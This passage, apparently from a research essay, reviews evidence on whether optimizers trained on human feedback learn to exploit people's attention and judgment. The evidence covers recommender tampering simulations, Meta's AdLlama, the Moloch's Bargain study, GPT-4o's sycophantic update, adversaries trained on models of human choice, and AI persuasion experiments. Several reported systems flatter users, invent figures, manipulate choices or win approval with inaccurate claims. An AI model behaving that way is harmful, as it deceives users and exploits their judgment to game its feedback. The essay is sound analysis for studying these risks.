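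Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed each of them 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The partisan users had a built-in weakness, in that seeing an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarization, but they greatly simplified the effect.

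Q-learning found a three-stage strategy. The recommender first identified which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the other side, which few users clicked on, and in the second half of the session it showed articles from the user's own side. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whose preferences it could not change.

The order makes sense arithmetically. The strongly left-wing user initially has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. If it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40% to 42% (an invented figure), the added clicks exceed that loss once more than 15 of them follow. Provoking the user is therefore worthwhile early in the session but not near the end, when too few articles remain.

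However, a much cruder rule earned about as many clicks by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then staying with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner kept settling on tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. The result also suggests that the incentive to tamper was weak even in a world designed to contain one, although the crude rule must have provoked some users by chance.

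Other assumptions about users give nearly the opposite result. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users notice when their opinions have moved too far from where they started, and each time they become less likely to click. If their chance of clicking halves each time, a user who starts at 80% is down to 10% after three times. When the recommendations and their friends' opinions are both far enough from a user's starting opinion, the user eventually stops clicking. The recommender then no longer influences them directly, though it can still do so through friends who keep clicking. The model assumes that people can recognize gradual changes in themselves, but successful manipulation would presumably prevent them from doing so.

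### Planning in real recommenders

Companies have used reinforcement learning in real products. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work led by YouTube, Meta and others that significantly improved performance, and Facebook experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications. Gains in engagement don't show whether these systems changed anyone's preferences, because planning can also raise engagement by helping a recommender avoid repetition or introduce people to subjects they already like.

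It is unclear how many feeds plan ahead today. The ranking formula that X published in August 2026 gives a post no credit for what the viewer does next week. YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time did count whatever people watched next, but a single visit leaves little time to change someone's tastes.

A company that uses A/B tests to choose its rankers could gradually select ones that change people's tastes, even if every ranker predicts only the next click. If a test follows the same people for a month, its results include any viewing that month that comes from changes in their tastes, so a version that causes such viewing is more likely to win. But most tests last a week or two, and small changes in taste would be hard to detect among all the other effects of a new version.

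Skeptics of Russell's argument can add that changing someone's preferences is slow and uncertain, while predicting more accurately what they already like increases engagement immediately. Extreme posts may also get clicks the first time people see them. If so, a ranker would promote them even if they didn't change anyone's views, and a feed full of them would not be evidence that the system had learned to radicalize its users.

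The experiments that switched ranking off or on give limited support to the claim that recommenders change political views, since only switching on X's ranking had a detectable effect. None tested whether a ranker had learned to change people because doing so was profitable.

The evidence is better for a more ordinary change, the habit formation measured in the 2020 screen-time experiment. A recommender that planned over several weeks could increase engagement by building such habits, without changing anyone's politics or taste in videos.

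### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms found that a small change to people's feeds could affect their viewing for weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign that ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

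The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect:

| | During the campaign | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |

These averages include many people who never saw a reminder, since only about 18% of the boosted group received one, compared with 2% of the others. If the boost affected only people who received a reminder because of it, their total use rose by about 13.5% and their late-night use by 93%. Those are surprisingly large effects for one clip of less than 30 seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day, and Luo and colleagues themselves describe them as unusually large. Their analysis also treats several days of one person's viewing as independent observations, which makes the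 estimates look more precise than they are. However, correcting for this would at most triple the margins of error for the campaign week, and the effects on late-night and total use would still be distinguishable from zero.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few videos about celebrities and related subjects. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign made it show them one, and it kept using the data from their responses after the boost ended.

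The mix of videos in the feeds fits this explanation. Games rose from 3.9% of recommended videos to about 4.1% and stayed there for the next eight weeks, while the shares of videos about books and cars fell. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had already been seeing often. Luo and colleagues also expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

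### Changed users or a better-informed recommender

The campaign could also have changed the users. Seeing a favorite actor might have made people more interested in celebrities, and the recommender might have responded to that change. To check this, Luo and colleagues measured the share of recommended videos that people played. It rose in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly larger for subjects related to celebrities. They take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the campaign's boost did not affect, stayed the same, so people had probably not become fonder of the app as a whole.

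A habit of staying up late is harder to rule out as an explanation. The platform factors in the time of day when scoring videos, so people who watch more at 2 a.m. will get more of whatever suits that hour. Their feeds could have changed because their habits had, even if the recommender had learned nothing new about their tastes.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the experiment is not an example of what Russell describes. People at the platform chose the intervention, and the recommender learned from the result without planning it. But the experiment suggests that one unfamiliar video can affect viewing for weeks, and a system able to plan that far ahead could learn to look for such videos.

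Better information is not necessarily good for users either. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender whose users never change. Each day it tries to pick the one of 1,000 videos that the user is most likely to finish. The chance of finishing depends equally on how well the video fits the user's preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match the user's weaknesses. Only the fit with preferences benefits the user.

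In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a recommender that started with no information about its users got them to finish fewer than 40% of its videos at first, but that share rose as it learned about them. One with full information about its users reached 77%, yet they would have been better off doing something else. When a system always chose the video the user would most enjoy, people finished only 46% of its choices but benefited from using it. A recommender that started with information only about people's preferences served them worse as it also learned their weaknesses. These results depend on how the simulation values people's time, but they show how a recommender could become more exploitative just by learning about its users, even if they don't change.

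The Chinese platform could have separated the two explanations by deleting the campaign week's records from the histories of a random half of the boosted users. If only the users with complete histories had kept watching more, the likely cause would have been the recommender's new information. If both halves had kept watching more, the likely cause would have been that the campaign changed the users.

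A similar experiment could test Russell's claim. A company would randomly assign users to either a recommender that plans over several weeks or one that predicts only the next response. After a few months, it would move everyone to the same new recommender, which would have no record of what they had watched, and compare what the two groups chose. A lasting difference between the groups would mean that the first recommenders had changed people. The company could then ask those people whether they were happy with the change.

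## From selecting content to generating it

A recommender can only show people items that somebody has already made. If nothing in its stock would hold a particular viewer's attention for more than a minute, a better ranking model can't change that. A generator, a model that produces new text, images or video, doesn't have this limit. If engineers train it on people's responses, it can make high-scoring items that nobody would have uploaded.

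On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said that social media first showed people posts from friends and accounts they followed, then added videos from creators, and would now add a third "huge corpus of content" made with AI. He argued that recommenders become more valuable as this supply grows.

### Creators as generators

Professional video creators already use past results to make new videos for rankers to choose from. Video sites show them how many people clicked on a video and when viewers left. A creator who sees a third of viewers leave during the introduction can shorten the next one, and rivals can copy whatever does well. The ranker promotes the new videos that perform best, and creators study those results in turn. YouTube creators who changed the length of their videos to suit watch time were part of such a loop.

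Imitating successful videos lets a search find more appealing ones than choosing among unrelated videos does. Suppose the appeal of videos follows a bell curve, and creators make 25 unrelated ones. The best will be about 1.97 standard deviations above average. The creators then make 25 imitations of it, which keep half of its advantage on average but vary as much as the first batch. They repeat this step twice, each time imitating the best video from the latest batch.

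| Round | Average appeal of the 25 videos | Appeal of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 3.69 |

These four rounds take 100 videos. The best of 100 unrelated videos would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and matching the last winner would take more than 5,000. Choosing from a larger stock brings quickly shrinking gains, as in headline tests, because the added videos come from the same distribution, whereas imitation shifts the whole distribution upward.

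The gains here also shrink, because each imitation keeps only half of the winner's advantage. If imitations kept 80%, the fourth winner would reach 5.8. A machine that copied the important features more reliably could therefore find much more appealing videos in the same number of attempts. But the example assumes that a better video always exists and that audiences don't tire of a format, as Upworthy's readers may have done.

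Human creators also hold back some content that would score well, out of taste, embarrassment or concern for their reputation. A generator lacks these restraints unless its developers build them in.

### Models that propose variants

The simplest way to use a generator is to have it write candidates and then test them as before. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this that Meta gave advertisers in November 2023. An advertiser types an ad, and a language model suggests other versions. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions. Meta's delivery system favors the ones that perform best.

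Meta's engineers trained the tool's first models to imitate examples of existing ads rewritten to follow instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A larger language model wrote the first set of rewrites, and contractors later added more. This training did not use click rates, so the models could offer more versions of an ad but had not learned which kinds attract clicks.

Jiang and colleagues don't compare these ads with human-written ones, so the lift from this first step is unknown. Advertisers use such tools heavily, though. Meta's post *2026* (2026) puts the combined revenue run-rate of its video generation tools at $10 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That figure measures how much business goes through the tools, not how much better the ads performed.

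### A model trained on clicks

Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, then trained a model called AdLlama on what Facebook users had clicked. Advertisers had often tested several texts for one ad while keeping the picture and target audience the same. The researchers turned these records into pairs in which one text had a higher click rate than the other. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score *r*. In the standard method they followed, the scores predict the winner of a pair:

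chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Next, they used reinforcement learning to make the ad-writing model produce texts that score well. It tried to maximize

score − *β* × (distance from the original model) − *α* × length.

The last term was there because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The distance term measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the imitation model it started as, and *β* sets how heavily training penalizes that movement.

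Ignoring length, the ideal solution multiplies the original model's probability of each text by e^(*r*/*β*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the original model nearly always writes ordinary ads that score 0, but once in a million attempts it writes a strange ad that scores 10. A ranker could show the strange ad only if somebody had uploaded it. With *β* at 1, the trained model would write it about 2% of the time, because e^10 is about 22,000. With *β* at 2, that falls to about once in 6,700 attempts.

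A low *β* lets the search go further, but also makes it depend on scores for texts unlike any that advertisers have tested. The strange ad may score 10 because people would find it irresistible or because the reward model's score is wrong, and only a test on real people can show which.

Meta ran such a test with 34,849 American advertisers from February 16 to April 25, 2024. It gave AdLlama to a randomly chosen group and an improved imitation model to the rest. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

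This lift is far larger than Kuaishou's gains in total app time from new ranking models, but AdLlama was compared with a weaker baseline, which had never been trained on clicks. Some of the lift may also come from selection, because advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from.

The test doesn't show whether AdLlama found any exploits, because nobody asked the people who clicked whether the ads had misled them. AdLlama also had only a single round of training on old results. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the performance of the model's own ads back into its training, which could lead it to write kinds of ads that don't appear in those results.

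### Moloch's Bargain

A generator trained to please an audience may learn to make false claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with simulated people. In the social media part, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, wrote posts about news articles, with instructions to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 characters, who read two posts at a time and picked one to like.

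El and Zou trained each model on the posts that most characters preferred. In a second version of the training, which usually worked better, the model also learned to predict what the characters said about the posts. They then had GPT-4o check posts about 1,024 new articles for any number that wasn't in the article. They call such numbers disinformation. For example, an article about a bombing in Pakistan reported at least 78 deaths, and one trained model's post said 80.

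They ran the study with two audiences: characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The table shows the results of the second version of the training.

| Model and audience | Share of comparisons won against its untrained version | Posts with an invented number before training | After training |
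|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, biographies | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, traits only | 55.7% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, traits only | 55.8% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

The study's best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from the first row. Posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. Llama's posts also got more likes after training, but it invented numbers less often, so false claims were not necessary for success.

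El and Zou also had the models write sales pitches and campaign speeches. Across all three tasks, the first audience's feedback usually led to more content that the researchers considered harmful, such as misleading product claims and populist rhetoric. With the second audience, populism and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but false numbers in campaign speeches did not. For elections, the abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from Qwen.

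Simulated audiences are a poor test of exploits of attention. These characters had to choose one of two posts, so they couldn't get bored, scroll past both or close the app. They saw only the posts and had no article to check them against, so the model faced no penalty for inventing a number. El and Zou point out that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, and that a simulated audience may prefer writing that resembles its own. A model trained on such an audience could be learning GPT-4o mini's weaknesses instead of people's.

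El and Zou did check one result with people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its success rate with simulated shoppers. This is fairly good evidence that training on simulated people can produce text that real people prefer. But the participants didn't judge any social media posts, and El and Zou don't report whether participants preferred the misleading descriptions to the accurate ones.

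### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

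OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. Unlike El and Zou's characters, ChatGPT's users could complain, and many did within days because the flattery was obvious, though a subtler version might have lasted longer.

### A loop for each viewer

A generator would be most closely tied to its feedback if it made something for one person, recorded the response and used it to make the next item. Neither AdLlama nor El and Zou's models worked this way. Many people saw each AdLlama ad, and El and Zou trained their models on what most of 20 characters preferred. There is no measured lift to report for such a system.

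One person's watch times can reveal a favorite topic, but they are far too few to train a large video model. A practical system would probably learn from all viewers and use each viewer's history to personalize the result, as recommenders do.

Cost is a further obstacle. If a 20-second video costs 10 cents to generate, an hour of videos made for one viewer costs $18. If a million people watch the same videos, the cost is less than a hundredth of a cent per viewer. A personal video would have to earn far more per viewing than a shared one to cover its cost. Text is much cheaper to generate, so a loop for each person is more likely to appear first in chatbots than in video feeds.

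### Vibes and Sora

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of only AI-generated videos. Meta put its feed, Vibes, inside its Meta AI app, while OpenAI released a separate app called Sora. Users decided what to generate in both, so the feeds tested whether people would watch a large supply of AI videos, but not what a generator could do if it learned from viewing time.

Sora was popular at first. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention and advertising money that go to short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's apps. One of its main features let people scan their faces and appear in generated videos. The research firm Appfigures estimated that downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*.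 Users spent an estimated $2.1 million in the app over its lifetime.

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it was closing the Sora app but gave no reason at the time. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the product has been unavailable since April 26. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the computing power that Sora consumed. The article also reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

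Sora's decline is weak evidence against generated content in general. Downloads count new users, so they don't show how long existing users stayed. The app also had trouble with deepfakes of real people, and OpenAI had to restrict videos of public figures. Those videos may have been part of the app's appeal.

Meta has been more positive about Vibes but has published little about its use. In October 2025, Zuckerberg said that retention was "looking good", and the company reported that people were generating over ten times as much media in the Meta AI app as before Vibes. Meta later said that the number of people generating media there each day had tripled in a year. *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* (Social Media Today, 2026) calls a similar comparison misleading, because the app had no easy way to make such videos until Vibes launched. Both figures also cover only the generation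 of media and don't show how long people spent watching it.

In February 2026, Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. It did not share usage numbers but said that people often sent the videos directly to friends (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*). The original Meta AI app was still available in September, when *Meta's new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* (The Business Times) described it as focused on generating images and short videos. By then, Meta had also introduced Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks for people. There is no evidence from Sora or Vibes that a generated feed holds people longer than a feed of human videos.

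### Images made for neurons

The closest evidence that generating a stimulus can work better than selecting one comes from two 2019 studies of vision in monkeys. Ponce and colleagues recorded from neurons in a part of the brain that helps recognize objects. They showed a monkey images from a generator, kept the ones that made a neuron fire most, and combined and altered them to make the next set. After many rounds, the generated images could make neurons fire more than the natural pictures the researchers tried.

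Bashivan and colleagues guided the search with an artificial neural network fitted to the responses of neurons in V4, an earlier stage of visual processing. They adjusted images to raise the firing that the network predicted, then showed them to the monkeys. Many of these images made the neurons fire more than natural images had. The method resembles AdLlama's, with predicted firing in place of predicted clicks.

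Both studies support the idea that searching possible images can find stronger stimuli than searching existing ones. But the researchers compared the generated images only with the natural images they showed, and a much larger collection might have contained some that worked as well.

The experiments also measured neurons' responses rather than behavior. The monkeys earned rewards for keeping their eyes on a fixed point, so the experiments couldn't show whether they would have chosen to look at the synthesized images for longer. Tinbergen's oversized eggs were much cruder stimuli, but he measured what the birds chose. A neuron in these regions responds to features such as shapes and textures, while whether an animal keeps looking also depends on many other neurons, including those involved in memory, hunger and boredom. An image that drives one visual neuron as hard as possible could therefore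 be dull to look at.

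## Whether the record on attention carries over to judgment

A search can find ways to hold people's attention without finding ways to make them believe something false. The fifth premise is that judgment resembles attention in the respects that matter. This premise is easiest to doubt when the evaluator is careful and has the time and motive to look for mistakes, like a mathematician checking a proof.

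### A video feed and a mathematician

One hypothetical system picks short videos for a viewer, and another writes proofs for a mathematician to approve or reject. Training rewards the second for approval, whether or not the proof is sound. The two tasks differ in six ways that affect how well a search for exploits can work.

| | Holding a viewer's attention | Misleading a careful evaluator | Who gains from the difference |
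|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of feedback | About 180 watch times an hour | Perhaps one verdict a day | Evaluator |
| Delay | Seconds | Hours or weeks | Evaluator |
| Cost per trial | Almost nothing | Several hours of an expert's time | Evaluator |
| Search space | Videos that people have uploaded | Anything the model can write | Optimizer |
| Effort and motive to resist | Low, since the viewer wants to relax | High, since finding errors is the job | Evaluator |
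| Chance to check or consult | Seldom used | Rereading, reference works, colleagues | Evaluator |

Five of the six differences make the evaluator harder to exploit than the viewer, but the first three mostly make feedback more expensive to collect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts changes in political opinion. At an average of nine minutes each, those conversations would take about 8,400 hours. In one hour, 313 people watching 20-second videos would produce as many watch times as there were conversations. If each verdict took a mathematician five hours at $100 an hour, the same number of verdicts would cost about $28 million.

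The large search space favors the optimizer because a model could write so many different things. Even with two options for each word, a 300-word reply has more than 10^90 possible versions. No search could try more than a tiny fraction of them, so the optimizer's advantage depends on predicting which ones are worth trying, and good predictions require feedback.

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't evaluate the answer carefully. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. A user who taps "thumbs up" after a few seconds has probably not checked the answer. A system trained on these ratings gets feedback about people's judgment almost as easily as a recommender gets feedback about their attention. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o may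 have been an early result of this kind of training.

### Training an adversary on a model of people

A developer who can't get enough feedback from people can train an optimizer against a model of them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this for three simple games. They considered training directly on people infeasible because of the delays and the number of trials required.

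The researchers first recorded people playing without interference and trained a neural network to predict each choice from what had happened before it. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

| Game | People used to build the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
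| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, compared with an expected 50% |
| Pressing a key for some symbols but not others | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing with a partner who aims to earn the most | 232 | 209 | The partner earned more than one who repaid at random |
| Investing with a partner who aims for equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayment |

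In the first game, each choice earns a smiley face, which is the reward, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares would give a reward, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. It tended to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was likely to miss them. This made the target look better even though both squares had the same number of rewards.

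In the second game, people are supposed to press the space bar when they see a common symbol but not when they see a rare one. The adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people make more mistakes, but spaced them out enough that people would not stay alert for them. In the investing game, the experimenters triple the person's investment, and the partner decides how much to return. The partner trained to maximize its earnings returned generous amounts at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

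The adversaries found these tactics without a theory of psychology, and some of the tactics depended on how people in particular choose. In the first game, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered the model of people toward the target 58% of the time, while one trained against that model did so 76% of the time. The second adversary was less effective with real people, who chose the target 70% of the time.

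People in the games had little chance to defend themselves. They couldn't see the rewards they had missed, consult anyone or investigate the other player, and they were playing for small sums. Some of the tactics are also old, since con artists have long built trust before betraying it.

George, Iyer and colleagues analyze how adversaries of this kind work in *Attractor Inversion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They fitted very small neural networks to people's choices and calculated the preference a person would settle into if the same outcome kept recurring. For one option that kept paying nothing, this preference rose from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing that option, the chance of choosing it rose from about 44% to 75%. People persisted with a choice that had stopped paying, as gamblers do after unpredictable rewards.

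In that game, George and colleagues found no significant change in how people responded to rewards. They also report that 36% of people resisted the adversary and that people's initial preferences predicted how susceptible they were (*r* = −0.60). If those preferences could be measured reliably, a system could choose its targets in advance. But people with an unusually low first measurement tend to score higher on the next one by chance, which could explain some of the correlation.

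### Pictures altered to fool machines

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to make a machine mislabel it. For example, it can make a machine label a bear as a truck while people still see a bear. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes affect people at all.

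In one experiment, about 390 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelet. The researchers had altered one copy to make machines see a cat and the other to make them see a truck. People could look for as long as they wanted before choosing which copy looked more like a cat. With the smallest alteration, at most 2 levels on a color scale from 0 to 255, they chose the copy altered to make machines see a cat 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to design the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger alterations affected people more, but people shown a single altered picture still usually identified it correctly.

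One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, considers this a warning. To him, the altered pictures suggest that the kind of precise control possible over artificial networks may extend to people. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he recalls losing two hours to Twitter, whose ranker he calls a "dead stupid" algorithm for rearranging existing posts. He expects he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated for his own brain.

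The pictures' effect on both people and machines can also support the opposite conclusion. If an alteration affects a person and several machines with different designs, it probably works through features they all use to recognize cats, such as edges and textures, rather than through a hidden flaw in one particular mind. Veerabadran and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and machines use. Consistent with this explanation, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports experiments in which people could often anticipate the labels machines would give such images.

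Even this agreement depends on the test. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a machine had labeled an image with a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. People could easily pick "volcano" from a list of unrelated objects, so the researchers also offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which share that feature. Veerabadran and colleagues cite this study's argument that agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on the choice of images.

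People may still have visual or mental flaws that machines lack, but a search for weaknesses in machines would find those human flaws only by accident. The adversaries trained on models of human choice and the images synthesized for monkeys' neurons are therefore more relevant to the fifth premise, though neither involved a careful evaluator.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Persuasion experiments come closer to judgment because they measure what people believe after reading arguments. They also provide the best evidence of how the effect changes as the persuader gets stronger. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model told to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers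 compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

| Change to the persuader | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for initial training | +1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o of about the same size | +3.50 |
| Picking the best of several replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Picking the best of several replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
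| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. This difference had a larger effect on persuasiveness than the 3.19 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in scale. OpenAI had not published what it changed, so the experiment can't show which part of the post-training made the model more persuasive.

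Picking the best of several replies was a direct search for persuasive text. At each turn, the model wrote 12 or 20 replies, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations selected the one predicted to change the person's mind most. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had anticipated the method, comparing it to having a team of speechwriters and using the best speech. Selecting replies this way raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their replies varied too little.

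Tactics based on people's psychology did surprisingly little. Recasting an issue to fit someone's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Telling it to use facts worked best of the eight strategies tested, but the claims it then made were often wrong. When told to use facts, the later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

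Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average one. They also estimate that each conversation would contain 22.1 checkable claims instead of 5.6, and that 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

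### AI against expert persuaders

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems competed with increasingly skilled people: ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose their own issues and were paid to research them. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them.

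| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The AI systems wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and the number of such claims closely tracked persuasion for both people and AI. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from making more claims in the same time, rather than from finding an argument that no debater could think of.

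The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

These effects mostly faded. Among participants resurveyed five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to have these conversations, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge helped a little, but participants were still far from being careful evaluators.

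### Evidence or exploitation

Changing someone's mind exploits their judgment if, for example, they rely on a false claim or mistake a large number of claims for a strong case. But a person who revises an opinion after learning a true and relevant fact has judged well.

The 2026 experiments give some reason to suspect exploitation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (*r* = 0.05). Checking the claims would have helped, but the conversations typically lasted only 14 minutes, and checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take 74 minutes.

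However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information in the 2025 study, it became no more persuasive. They suspect that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, not a cause of persuasion. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better test would be to tell people afterward which claims were false and which important facts the model had left out, then ask for their opinion again. If their change of mind lasted, it would look more like persuasion by evidence.

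### Two inferences from the same record

People who agree on all these results can still draw opposite conclusions about stronger optimizers. One inference starts from how limited the successful searches were. Rankers chose among posts people had already written, EA's optimizer among 100 boards per level, and the reward model for persuasion among at most 20 replies. Their feedback was clicks, seconds of viewing, or a number somebody gave after a short conversation. They still found ways to hold attention and change opinions, some of which their designers had not expected.

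Such limited searches are very unlikely to have already found the most effective ways to influence people. Future optimizers can write new material, learn from richer feedback and practice on better models of people. On this view, they should find much more effective methods, including some that work on careful people.

The other inference is that stronger search will bring more of the same, with smaller gains each time. The searches found quarrels, suspense, unpredictable rewards and a flood of facts, all of which were familiar before any machine used them. Advertisers, preachers and con artists had spent centuries searching for ways to influence people, with immediate feedback from real audiences. Machines mostly made the old methods faster and more precise, and recent recommenders have added only fractions of a percent to time spent. If the trend in persuasion continued unchanged, adding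 10 points through larger models alone would take about two million times as much computing power (10^(10/1.59)). Hackenburg and colleagues note that there may also be psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

One side can reply that small gains over an already strong system don't rule out a large gain from a new method. Better post-training increased persuasion more than much greater scale was predicted to. The other side can reply that early success needn't be a coincidence, because if there is a ceiling, even a small search will find something close to the best.

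### Inputs that nobody has tried

Both inferences depend on whether effects stop at a ceiling or some rare input would have far more effect than anything tested so far. As with headlines, a small search can't show which is true.

A good record on ordinary inputs doesn't show that judgment would withstand a search for its errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a neural network trained on a million points to identify which of two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, a point came from. It made no errors on 10 million samples, but the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions, so it would still assign some points on each sphere to the other. Ten million correct answers imply that errors are rare, probably fewer than three in 10 million, but a search aimed at errors can still find them. A mathematician with a perfect record on colleagues' proofs could likewise have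 trouble with proofs selected only because they win approval.

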